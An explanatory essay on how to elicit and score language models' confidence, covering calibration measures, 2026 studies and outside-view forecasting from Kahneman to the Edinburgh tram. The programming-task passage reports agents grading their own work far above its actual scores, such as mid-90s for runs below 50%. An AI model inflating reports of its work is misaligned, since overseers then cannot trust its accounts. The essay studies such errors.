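# Asking AI systems how hard a question is for others instead of how sure they are

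## Two ways to ask a model about its reliability, and how to score the replies

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to questions and instructions. Some of its replies are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as smoothly as the right ones. People who rely on a model therefore want a number with each answer that shows how far to trust it. A hospital could use that number to send doubtful cases to a doctor, and a programmer could have the model decline to answer when the number is low. The obvious way to get the number is to ask the model how sure it is. Another way is to ask it how hard the question is for other people or other models, on the theory that it is also likely to fail on questions that most of them get wrong.

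Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" A user could follow it up in any of these wordings:

- How sure are you that your answer is correct?
- What share of people would get this right?
- Would other AI models get this right?

When a model is asked how sure it is, a reply of "60%" is self-reported confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is correct. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, the model either wrote "Canberra" or it didn't, so a single case cannot show that 60% was a bad figure. To test the figure, someone has to collect many answers the model rated at 60% and check whether about six in ten are right.

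When a model replies "60%" about people, it is guessing what share of them would answer this one question correctly, which a survey could measure. If 580 of 1,000 adults answer Canberra, the guess was two points too high. The measured share is the question's difficulty for others (a high figure means an easy question), and the model's guess is an estimate about others. The estimate has to specify a population, since 1,000 Australians will do better than 1,000 Europeans. A reply about other models is also an estimate about others, and anyone can check it by asking ten models the question and counting the correct answers.

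Even a perfect estimate of how other people would do can differ from the model's own chance of being right. Many people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, but a model trained on thousands of pages about Canberra will hardly ever make that mistake. Its estimate that 60% of people would answer correctly could be accurate and still greatly understate its own reliability.

Models answer differently when only who the question is about changes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which are models that work through tasks with tools such as a command line, can judge and control their own working time. It asked models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Across 4,100 fresh sessions, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for the human than for itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6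 Sol about three times longer. Changing the verb from "complete" to "finish" moved the estimates by only about 10%. Both models also gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent", although that description fits them both. Because the models estimated time rather than correctness, these results don't show which wording better predicts a model's errors.

### Getting a model to state its confidence

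Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before or after it answers. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) did both. An early prompt showed the model only the question, asked for its likelihood of solving it from 0 to 100%, and told it not to attempt a solution. The model then answered in a separate step. A late prompt showed it the question and its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The late estimate can draw on a worked solution, but it requires the model to produce a full answer first. If a study asks a model about itself after it answers but about others before it answers, comparing the two estimates mixes the effect of timing with the effect of whom the question is about.

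The format also varies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models give an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 in the same reply, with a prompt explaining that 25 meant guessing among the four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) had models reason first and then, on multiple-choice questions, give every option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In a yes/no format known as P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, and the researcher reads off the probability it assigns to "True". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used P(True) alongside a percentage and a scale of verbal phrases.

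Some prompts leave it unclear whether the model should give a probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks how likely the answer is to be correct, but then explains that 70 means "moderately confident". A model could follow that instruction faithfully and still be right on 90% of the answers it rates 70.

Researchers can also estimate reliability without asking the model about it, in two ways. If they have access to token probabilities, which the model computes when it picks each next word or piece of a word, they can combine the probabilities for the answer into a score. They can also use repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times and measuring the share of replies that agree.

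### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two largely independent ways, calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its share of the *n* answers:

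ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | mean confidence in b − accuracy in b |

An ECE of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence was above or below accuracy, so researchers usually report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy.

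The Brier score works on single answers. With stated probability p and outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. Stating 50% every time earns 0.25, and guessing among four options while stating 25% earns 0.1875 on average. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

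which is smallest when p equals q. Nothing is gained by shading the number up or down, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score splits into parts. Put answers with the same stated probability into one group. Let group k hold a fraction w of all the answers, with stated probability p_k and observed accuracy o_k, and let ō be the accuracy over everything. Within a group, the average of (p_k − y)² equals (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

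Brier = Σ w(p_k − o_k)² − Σ w(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The sum containing p_k is the calibration error, which is similar to ECE but uses squared differences. The sum with the minus sign is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The remaining term depends only on how often the model is right.

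AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, AUROC can evaluate any numerical score, including a guess at the share of people who would get the question right. ECE is unsuitable for such a guess because it treats the number as the model's own chance of success.

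Ten answers are enough to show how far the measures can part. Seven are right and three are wrong, and two signals grade them:

| Answers | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | right | 70% | 90% |
| One | right | 70% | 80% |
| Three | wrong | 70% | 80% |

Signal A gives every answer 70%, and 70% of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Signal B is overconfident about the four answers it rates at 80%, since only one of them is right, but rechecking just those four would catch every error.

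| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.28 |
| Calibration error (Brier part) | 0 | 0.127 |
| Resolution (Brier part) | 0 | 0.135 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Signal B's AUROC compares each of the 7 right answers with each of the 3 wrong ones, which gives 21 pairs. The six right answers at 90% rank above the wrong answer in all 18 of their pairs, and the one at 80% ties in its three. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 19.5/21. The two signals have nearly equal Brier scores for opposite reasons, which only the split shows.

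Signal B is also easier to repair. Anyone who knew these results could relabel 90% as 100% and 80% as 25%, and the Brier score would fall to 0.075. In practice, one fits a curve to past results and applies it to new questions. Relabelling doesn't help signal A, because every answer would still carry the same number. Discrimination is therefore harder to get than calibration, and it is the better first test of whether one question to a model works better than another.

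The two measures also diverge in real models. In Kale's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's early estimates on trivia questions had an ECE of only 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.656. On logic puzzles, its ECE was far worse, at 0.341, but its AUROC was better, at 0.767. Asking late instead of early raised the model's AUROC on maths from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791. On the logic puzzles, asking late worsened both measures, lowering AUROC to 0.695 and raising ECE to 0.472. So the advice to ask after the model has answered often holds, but not always.

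*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. Of the 87 problems that survived an audit, it solved nine, or 10%, after forecasting 62% on average. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%, and far worse than the 0.093 for always stating 10%. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Nine successes are few, and some of the solved problems were closely related and settled by a single argument, so the ranking could look weaker on a new list. The overconfidence is too large to be explained that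 way.

ECE can barely change while the ranking changes substantially. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probabilities after different preceding text. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, ECE was 0.309 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.308 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, while AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The scores were much too low in one setting and too high in the other, and ECE does not distinguish between these errors. Kim and Kang therefore recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE.

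Some signals fail on every measure. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an on-device model that states an average of 98.8% confidence in its answers to factual questions. Its stated confidence barely varies, so it cannot rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and its AUROC is 0.471.

### Where self-reports stand in 2026

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

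That nine-point excess averages overconfidence on some question sets with underconfidence on others. GPT-4o solved 36% of logic problems from the American law-school admission test but stated 86% confidence in its answers. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it was right 93% of the time but stated a lower confidence, 79%.

People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in 1977. It can arise without vanity, simply because confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy. Suppose accuracy drops from 95% on an easy test to 35% on a hard one, while confidence drops only from 85% to 65%. Confidence is then ten points too low on the easy test and thirty points too high on the hard one.

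Law-school puzzles and reading passages differ in many ways besides difficulty, though. To vary only difficulty, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability for any guess, so the difficulty of each question can be calculated without using the models' results.

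With a margin of one year, the hardest level, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between those extremes, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46, so the models adjusted for difficulty only a little more than half as much as they should have.

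The average covers two different groups. Five of the models were reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of working before they answer. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six, and their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, against 0.48. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged close to 80% and hardly changed between questions, so its overconfidence rose almost exactly one for one with difficulty. Memorisation may explain part of the reasoning models' lead, since an automated check found strong signs of memorised life-table values in over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 replies and still had an ECE of 0.040.

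Michael and colleagues also found that the non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval replies. Round numbers have little effect on calibration but do more harm to ranking, because they create ties.

Later models no longer all err in the same direction. On ConfidenceBench's 200 private questions, written to provoke several kinds of mistake, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories and had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that score with higher accuracy, 83% against 76%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right.

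The confidence a model states depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol put almost every answer between 90 and 100. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell a writer's age, it averaged 62, and its confidence had no detectable correlation with being right. In the same study, Fable 5's correlation was weakly positive, at 0.12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was negative, at −0.14, meaning it stated slightly more confidence when it was wrong. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, while confidence varied much less within each model, so on this task a stated confidence is better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer is correct.

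*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task, naming the author of an anonymous text. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time, so even this low threshold was enough to select mostly correct answers.

Results on long programming tasks are similarly mixed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used ProgramBench, which gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way, and scores the result with hidden tests. After each run, they asked the agent, "How well did you do?", and had it grade itself from 0 to 100. This grade estimates a score rather than the probability of being correct, but one can compare it with the actual score in much the same way. In an earlier round, where the agents graded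 themselves during the run, at the end, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated themselves by about 20 points on average.

Of their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overrated its work, with grades in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its own, typically by more than ten points, and gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Part of this difference may be because Opus 5 reached 96.8% on its first turn, against 82.0% for Sol, so Opus 5 had little room to overrate itself. When the two agents tried to rebuild php-src, the software that runs the PHP programming language, they scored 7% and 14.5%. Both graded themselves at around 70, so even Opus 5, which usually underrated itself, was more than 50 points too high.

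## The outside view and reference-class forecasting

The two agents that graded their php-src rebuilds at around 70 based their grades on the work itself. Someone who had never seen the work, but knew how agents usually score on programs of that size, might have guessed closer to the actual score. Psychologists call a prediction based on the details of a case an inside view, and one based on the results of similar cases an outside view. Most research on the difference concerns people, such as students with a deadline and planners of railways and dams.

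The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which they published as a paper in 1979. It distinguishes singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns outcomes in similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot and the author's style are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people who have both kinds rely mainly on the singular, even when it is scant and unreliable.

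This habit does the most harm in planning. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent ones each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People who think through the steps of a plan seldom combine these small chances. Someone who asks how long such buildings usually take doesn't need to, because those times already include the delays.

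Kahneman encountered the problem himself on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts that all the members wrote down how long they thought the project would take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

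The expert already knew about the other teams, but used that knowledge only when a colleague asked about them. Asking a language model about other people or other models is meant to have a similar effect. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued more generally that people treat each problem as unique, anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and neglect statistics on past cases.

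Even a small hint can change a forecast. Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, which both groups already knew. Their average expectation was 20% lower, though they were still overconfident.

### Correcting an intuitive estimate

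Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw their intuitions away. Their procedure keeps the intuitive estimate and moves it toward the average of similar cases:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar cases with outcomes that one knows or can estimate.
2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular about the case.
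4. Judge how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation r that runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).
5. Correct the intuitive estimate:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. With r at 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. With r at 0.2, it would be 5,600. With r at 0, every book of that kind would get an estimate of 4,000, which is right on average but useless for choosing between manuscripts, like signal A's flat 70% in the earlier example of ten answers.

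The formula corrects for how people seem to make such estimates. An editor who finds a manuscript better than 95% of others tends to predict sales in the top 5%. If the impression is z standard deviations above average, the editor predicts sales z standard deviations above average. Linear regression, which minimises the squared error, predicts sales only r × z standard deviations above average, so the formula multiplies the distance between the editor's prediction and the average by r.

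This correction works only if the editor has not already allowed for uncertainty. An editor who had cautiously said 8,800 would end up at 6,880 after it, which is too low. Kahneman and Tversky therefore suggest that the expert estimate what share of books would have made a stronger impression and what share sell more than the predicted number. If the two shares are about equal, the prediction was as extreme as the impression and needs the correction.

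The hard part is finding r. A publisher with records can compute it from past predictions and sales. Without records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two books would sell more. Their index is twice that proportion minus 1, so it is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect ordering. An expert who is right about 80% of pairs scores 0.6. The index resembles AUROC, which also counts correctly ordered pairs. Kahneman and Tversky call it a crude stand-in for r, and the difference can matter. If impressions and sales followed a joint normal distribution, ordering 80% of pairs correctly would imply a correlation of 0.81 rather than 0.6, and the corrected estimate would be about 10,500 copies.

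Their report also gives a formula for the range around an estimate. Under standard assumptions, if an interval of width c covers 90% of the class, the matching interval for a single case has width c × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 therefore narrows the range by only 8%, and a correlation of 0.6 by 20%. People give much narrower ranges. When they state ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth typically falls outside more than 25% of the time.

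People err more where they know less, in line with the hard-easy effect. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, 15% of such ranges missed the distance from London to Tel Aviv, and 28% missed the nearly equal distance from New Delhi to Peking. Weather forecasters were an exception, as their ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as they should. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to forecasting similar situations repeatedly and learning the result each time.

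Kahneman and Tversky offered all this as advice, and noted that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky also coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it in five studies of students.

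The first study followed 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Those who finished during the study had predicted that they would need 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Even their average estimate for how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could was only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.77), but nearly all of the predictions were too low.

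People were also too optimistic about when they would finish everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of them by then. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task and only 7% were about past experience.

In the fourth study, 123 students received a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and a computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out what that history implied for this assignment and described how that might happen. In the fifth study, observers predicted when students from the first group would finish,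 after seeing each student's own prediction along with the student's plans, past record or both.

| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled their past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who applied their past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers of the students without a prompt | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

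Recalling the past did not by itself make students less optimistic. They acknowledged that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish well ahead of it. Students who had to apply their past experience to the present task were no longer too optimistic on average, but their errors were just as large, because predictions that were too long now balanced those that were too short. Their predictions correlated more strongly with actual times, at 0.75 against 0.60 for students without a prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

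Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students themselves. The observers overestimated how long the students would take, and their predictions correlated with the actual times about as well as the students' own did (between 0.51 and 0.64, depending on what the observers saw, compared with 0.60). Observers like these can correct for a person's optimism without being any better at predicting which people will be late.

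A strict outside view would have been even less accurate than the students' optimistic forecasts. Buehler and colleagues found that students remembered finishing similar work an average of 1.3 days before the deadline, which implies 5.7 days for the one-week assignment and 12.7 for the two-week one. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days, and their own forecasts, averaged over all three groups, were 3.9 and 7.9. The reference class was wrong, either because the students misremembered or because an hour's work in an experiment was unlike their usual assignments.

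### Flyvbjerg's method and the Edinburgh tram

Large building projects have written records, so their planners don't need to rely on memory. In the early 2000s, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for such projects, called reference class forecasting. It predicts the cost overrun, the percentage by which the final cost exceeds the estimate, rather than the total cost. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended this change of unit because a tram and a tunnel have very different total costs, but their planners may be similarly optimistic when budgeting.

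Flyvbjerg divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Find out how far each project overran, and build a distribution of the overruns.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution, and raise its estimate accordingly.

The increase, called an uplift, depends on how much risk the funder accepts. An uplift large enough to cover the overruns on half of past projects gives an even chance of staying within budget, and planners call it P50. A P80 uplift covers the overruns on 80% of past projects.

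According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the first practical use of reference-class forecasting was in 2004, for a proposed second line of the Edinburgh tram. The forecast started from the planners' estimate of £320 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that a reference class of 46 rail projects showed that the promoters' figures were optimistic, which led to a re-evaluation of the line.

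The tram that Edinburgh then built took another course. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, reconstruct how its planners arrived at their budget. By 2007, government guidance based on the 46 rail projects gave these uplifts:

| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift for rail projects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 80% |

The final business case of December 2007 estimated the cost of the line from the airport to Newhaven at £498 million, including £49 million for risk. To calculate the risk allowance, the planners listed possible mishaps, judged the likelihood and cost of each, and simulated the combinations. They concluded that an allowance of 15% of construction costs gave a 90% chance of staying within budget. The rail projects needed an allowance of more than 60% for the same chance.

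The tram's cost overran by 52% in real terms. That was unremarkable for the rail class, in which between a fifth and a half of projects had larger overruns. The first section also stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven. When the city later planned the remaining stretch, it commissioned a reference class forecast from Oxford Global Project.

A 40% uplift would have given a budget of £629 million if added to the base estimate, or £697 million if added to the estimate that already included the planners' risk allowance. Both exceed the £545 million that the Scottish Government and the city had committed. The planners defended their lower figure by saying that their 90% allowance was larger than the official one, which the guidance set at the average simulated risk plus 6% of the cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that, for the line and a planned branch together, the planners' allowance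 was £51.6 million, while the official rule would have given £72.6 million.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's correction, the uplift gives no weight to the planners' opinion about the overrun, which amounts to setting r at 0. If planners' opinions had a correlation of 0.2 with real overruns, the correction would lower the 40% to 40 + 0.2 × (15 − 40), or 35%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier distrust such adjustments unless objective evidence supports them, because they can bring back the planners' optimism.

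One tram project is weak evidence for the method, since a single overrun of 52% fits many distributions, and a fair test needs many projects. Flyvbjerg had also helped build the reference class of rail projects that this review used to judge the planners.

### Whether such forecasts did better

The largest direct comparison is Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021). Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003. An earlier government review of 50 projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Park found an average overrun of 5% in 39 transport projects approved after the change and finished before 2019.

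Part of that improvement comes simply from setting higher budgets. A project estimated at £100 million that costs £140 million overruns by 40%. With a 40% uplift, it would have met its budget exactly, although nobody had learned anything about the project. The two groups also differ, since the earlier review covered public procurement more broadly, and Park could include only completed projects with full records.

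A test of calibration is more informative. British budgets were supposed to have an even chance of holding, and 24 of the 39 projects, or 62%, stayed within them. Chance could explain the difference from half. Park compared them with 68 American projects whose planners had used simulations and aimed for a 70% chance. Only 36 of those, or 53%, stayed within budget, so the British projects came closer to their intended rate.

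A uniform uplift cannot rank the projects in a class by risk, so it did not tell planners which ones would go wrong. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. Park considers the British forecasts more stable, but the wide spread shows how much of each project's outcome remained unpredicted.

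Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money but also blocked others that paid off. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, includes this study among 61 articles, most of which favour the method under some conditions.

The conditions mostly concern how much the forecaster knows about the case. With data on 420 public buildings in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri got the best forecasts from reference classes before the design was complete, and from statistical models of the particular building afterwards. The correction formula would lead us to expect this, since r rises as information about the case improves. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference classes beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to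 the new one.

Cantarelli and colleagues also describe failures. In Iceland, Fridgeirsson saw no need for the method because road forecasts were already accurate. Themsen followed a large Danish public project for years and concluded that the method did not improve its estimates, which people with a stake in the result still negotiated. Sponsors can also submit a lower first estimate when they know that an uplift will follow, and a correction based on older estimates then fails.

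Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, tested a training module in tournaments for forecasting world events, which American intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. The module took less than an hour, and its opening advice was to look for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past events, and check how often those events turned out a given way. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The module also taught them to use statistical models, update their forecasts and review their mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

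### Which class to use

Every case belongs to many classes, and the forecast can depend on which one is used. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. The author's own books may be the most similar but too few to show the full range of outcomes, while hardback novels are numerous but vary widely.

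In Edinburgh the choice had a price. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe several classes that the tram's planners used or could have used:

| Class | What it implied for the tram |
|---|---|
| Seven light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland | No overrun above 25% |
| Three road schemes, labelled "standard" civil engineering | A starting uplift of 44% |
| Thirteen "non-standard" civil engineering projects | A starting uplift of 66% |
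| 46 rail projects | 40% for an even chance, 57% for an 80% chance |

In 2005 the planners argued that the tram was a standard project, which put it in a class with three roads. They then cut the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing the 237 risks on their list. An outside view can therefore be as optimistic as an inside view if the people who want the project also choose the reference class.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Many take it as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that it is also a problem for the main rival theories, because they too must specify which facts about a case its probability depends on. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On that view, a large overrun on the tram has one probability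 given that the tram is a rail project and another given that it is a standard civil engineering project, and neither is the overrun's unconditional probability.

That may settle what the numbers mean, but a city council still has to approve one budget. Hans Reichenbach, an earlier frequentist, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but statistics become less reliable as the class narrows. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam faced this trade-off with 52 projects. Matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects to base them on.

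Statisticians often avoid the choice by combining a narrow class with a wide one. Suppose seven similar tramlines overran by 10% on average and all rail projects by 40%. Suppose also that projects within a class vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the averages of narrow classes vary around the wide average with a standard deviation of 20. Under standard assumptions, the weight on a narrow class of n projects is

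n / (n + 40²/20²) = n / (n + 4)

With seven tramlines the weight is 0.64, and the estimate is 40 + 0.64 × (10 − 40), or about 21%. With only two, the estimate would be 30%. This formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction, with the narrow class in place of the intuition. Someone must still judge which tramlines count as similar, but the weighting limits how far a small, favourable class can distort the estimate.

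Past results can also help to choose between classes, because a narrower class is worth using only if its members turn out differently from the rest. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using statistical tests to decide which project types belong together. In their data, light-rail projects overran much like other rail projects, so a class of light rail alone would have left out useful data.

In the essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that people now use the term for many different methods, including using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging several opinions, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not support the other methods, but they gain credibility from the shared name. Kokotajlo recommends saying which method one means.

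These methods arguably do have something in common, since they all check reasoning about the case against something outside it. The term is a useful reminder to make that check, but it is less useful as an argument because two people can both take "the outside view" and reach opposite conclusions.

The complaint also applies to questions for language models, because a model's answer belongs both to the class of its own answers to similar questions and to the class of people's answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions about capitals correctly, but only 60% of people get Australia's right. The model's record can be used to correct overconfidence, but it gives the same 98% for every capital, so it can't be used to predict which one the model will get wrong. People's results vary by question and could be used to predict that, provided the same questions are hard for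 both people and the model.

A model that guesses those results is closer to the curriculum expert, who relied on memory of other teams, than to Flyvbjerg, who used data from 46 completed railways. Such a guess can only be as good as the guesser's knowledge of how others do, and people make errors when judging what others know.

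## How well people judge what others know

After answering a series of questions, people usually estimate that they got a smaller share right than their confidence in each answer implies. For instance, someone who was 70% sure of each answer may think that only half were right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991, *Probabilistic Mental Models*) named this gap the confidence-frequency effect and tested it on students in Konstanz, Germany.

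In their first experiment, 80 students answered 350 two-choice questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and covered every pair in a random sample of 25 large cities. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. A second experiment used a similar design with 97 new students. Its figures below come from the students who also made an estimate after every 50 questions.

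| Experiment and questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 53% | 67% | about 51% |
| First, cities | 72% | 71% | about 53% |
| Second, general knowledge | 57% | 71% | 52% |
| Second, cities | 75% | 79% | 64% |

On the general knowledge questions, confidence was about 14 points too high, but the estimated totals were nearly right. On the questions about cities, the estimated totals were far too low, while confidence was nearly right. Warning students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and neither did offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne.

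Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the results by the reference class behind each judgement. A student who can't recall the populations of two cities looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. When only one of two large cities had a team, it was the bigger city 91% of the time, so a student who is 91% confident because of that cue will be well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs. But quiz writers favour questions on which the usual cues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong). When students estimate how many answers they got right, they think of earlier quizzes and the traps in them instead of cities. Their estimates are therefore about right for an ordinary quiz but too low for random pairs of cities.

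In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students expected to have got some of their "100% confident" answers wrong. Most explained that they had felt certain of each answer, but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which. An estimate of 26 out of 50 doesn't show which answers are wrong either, since it gives every question the same 52% chance of being right. The students were also still judging their own performance, on fifty answers together instead of one.

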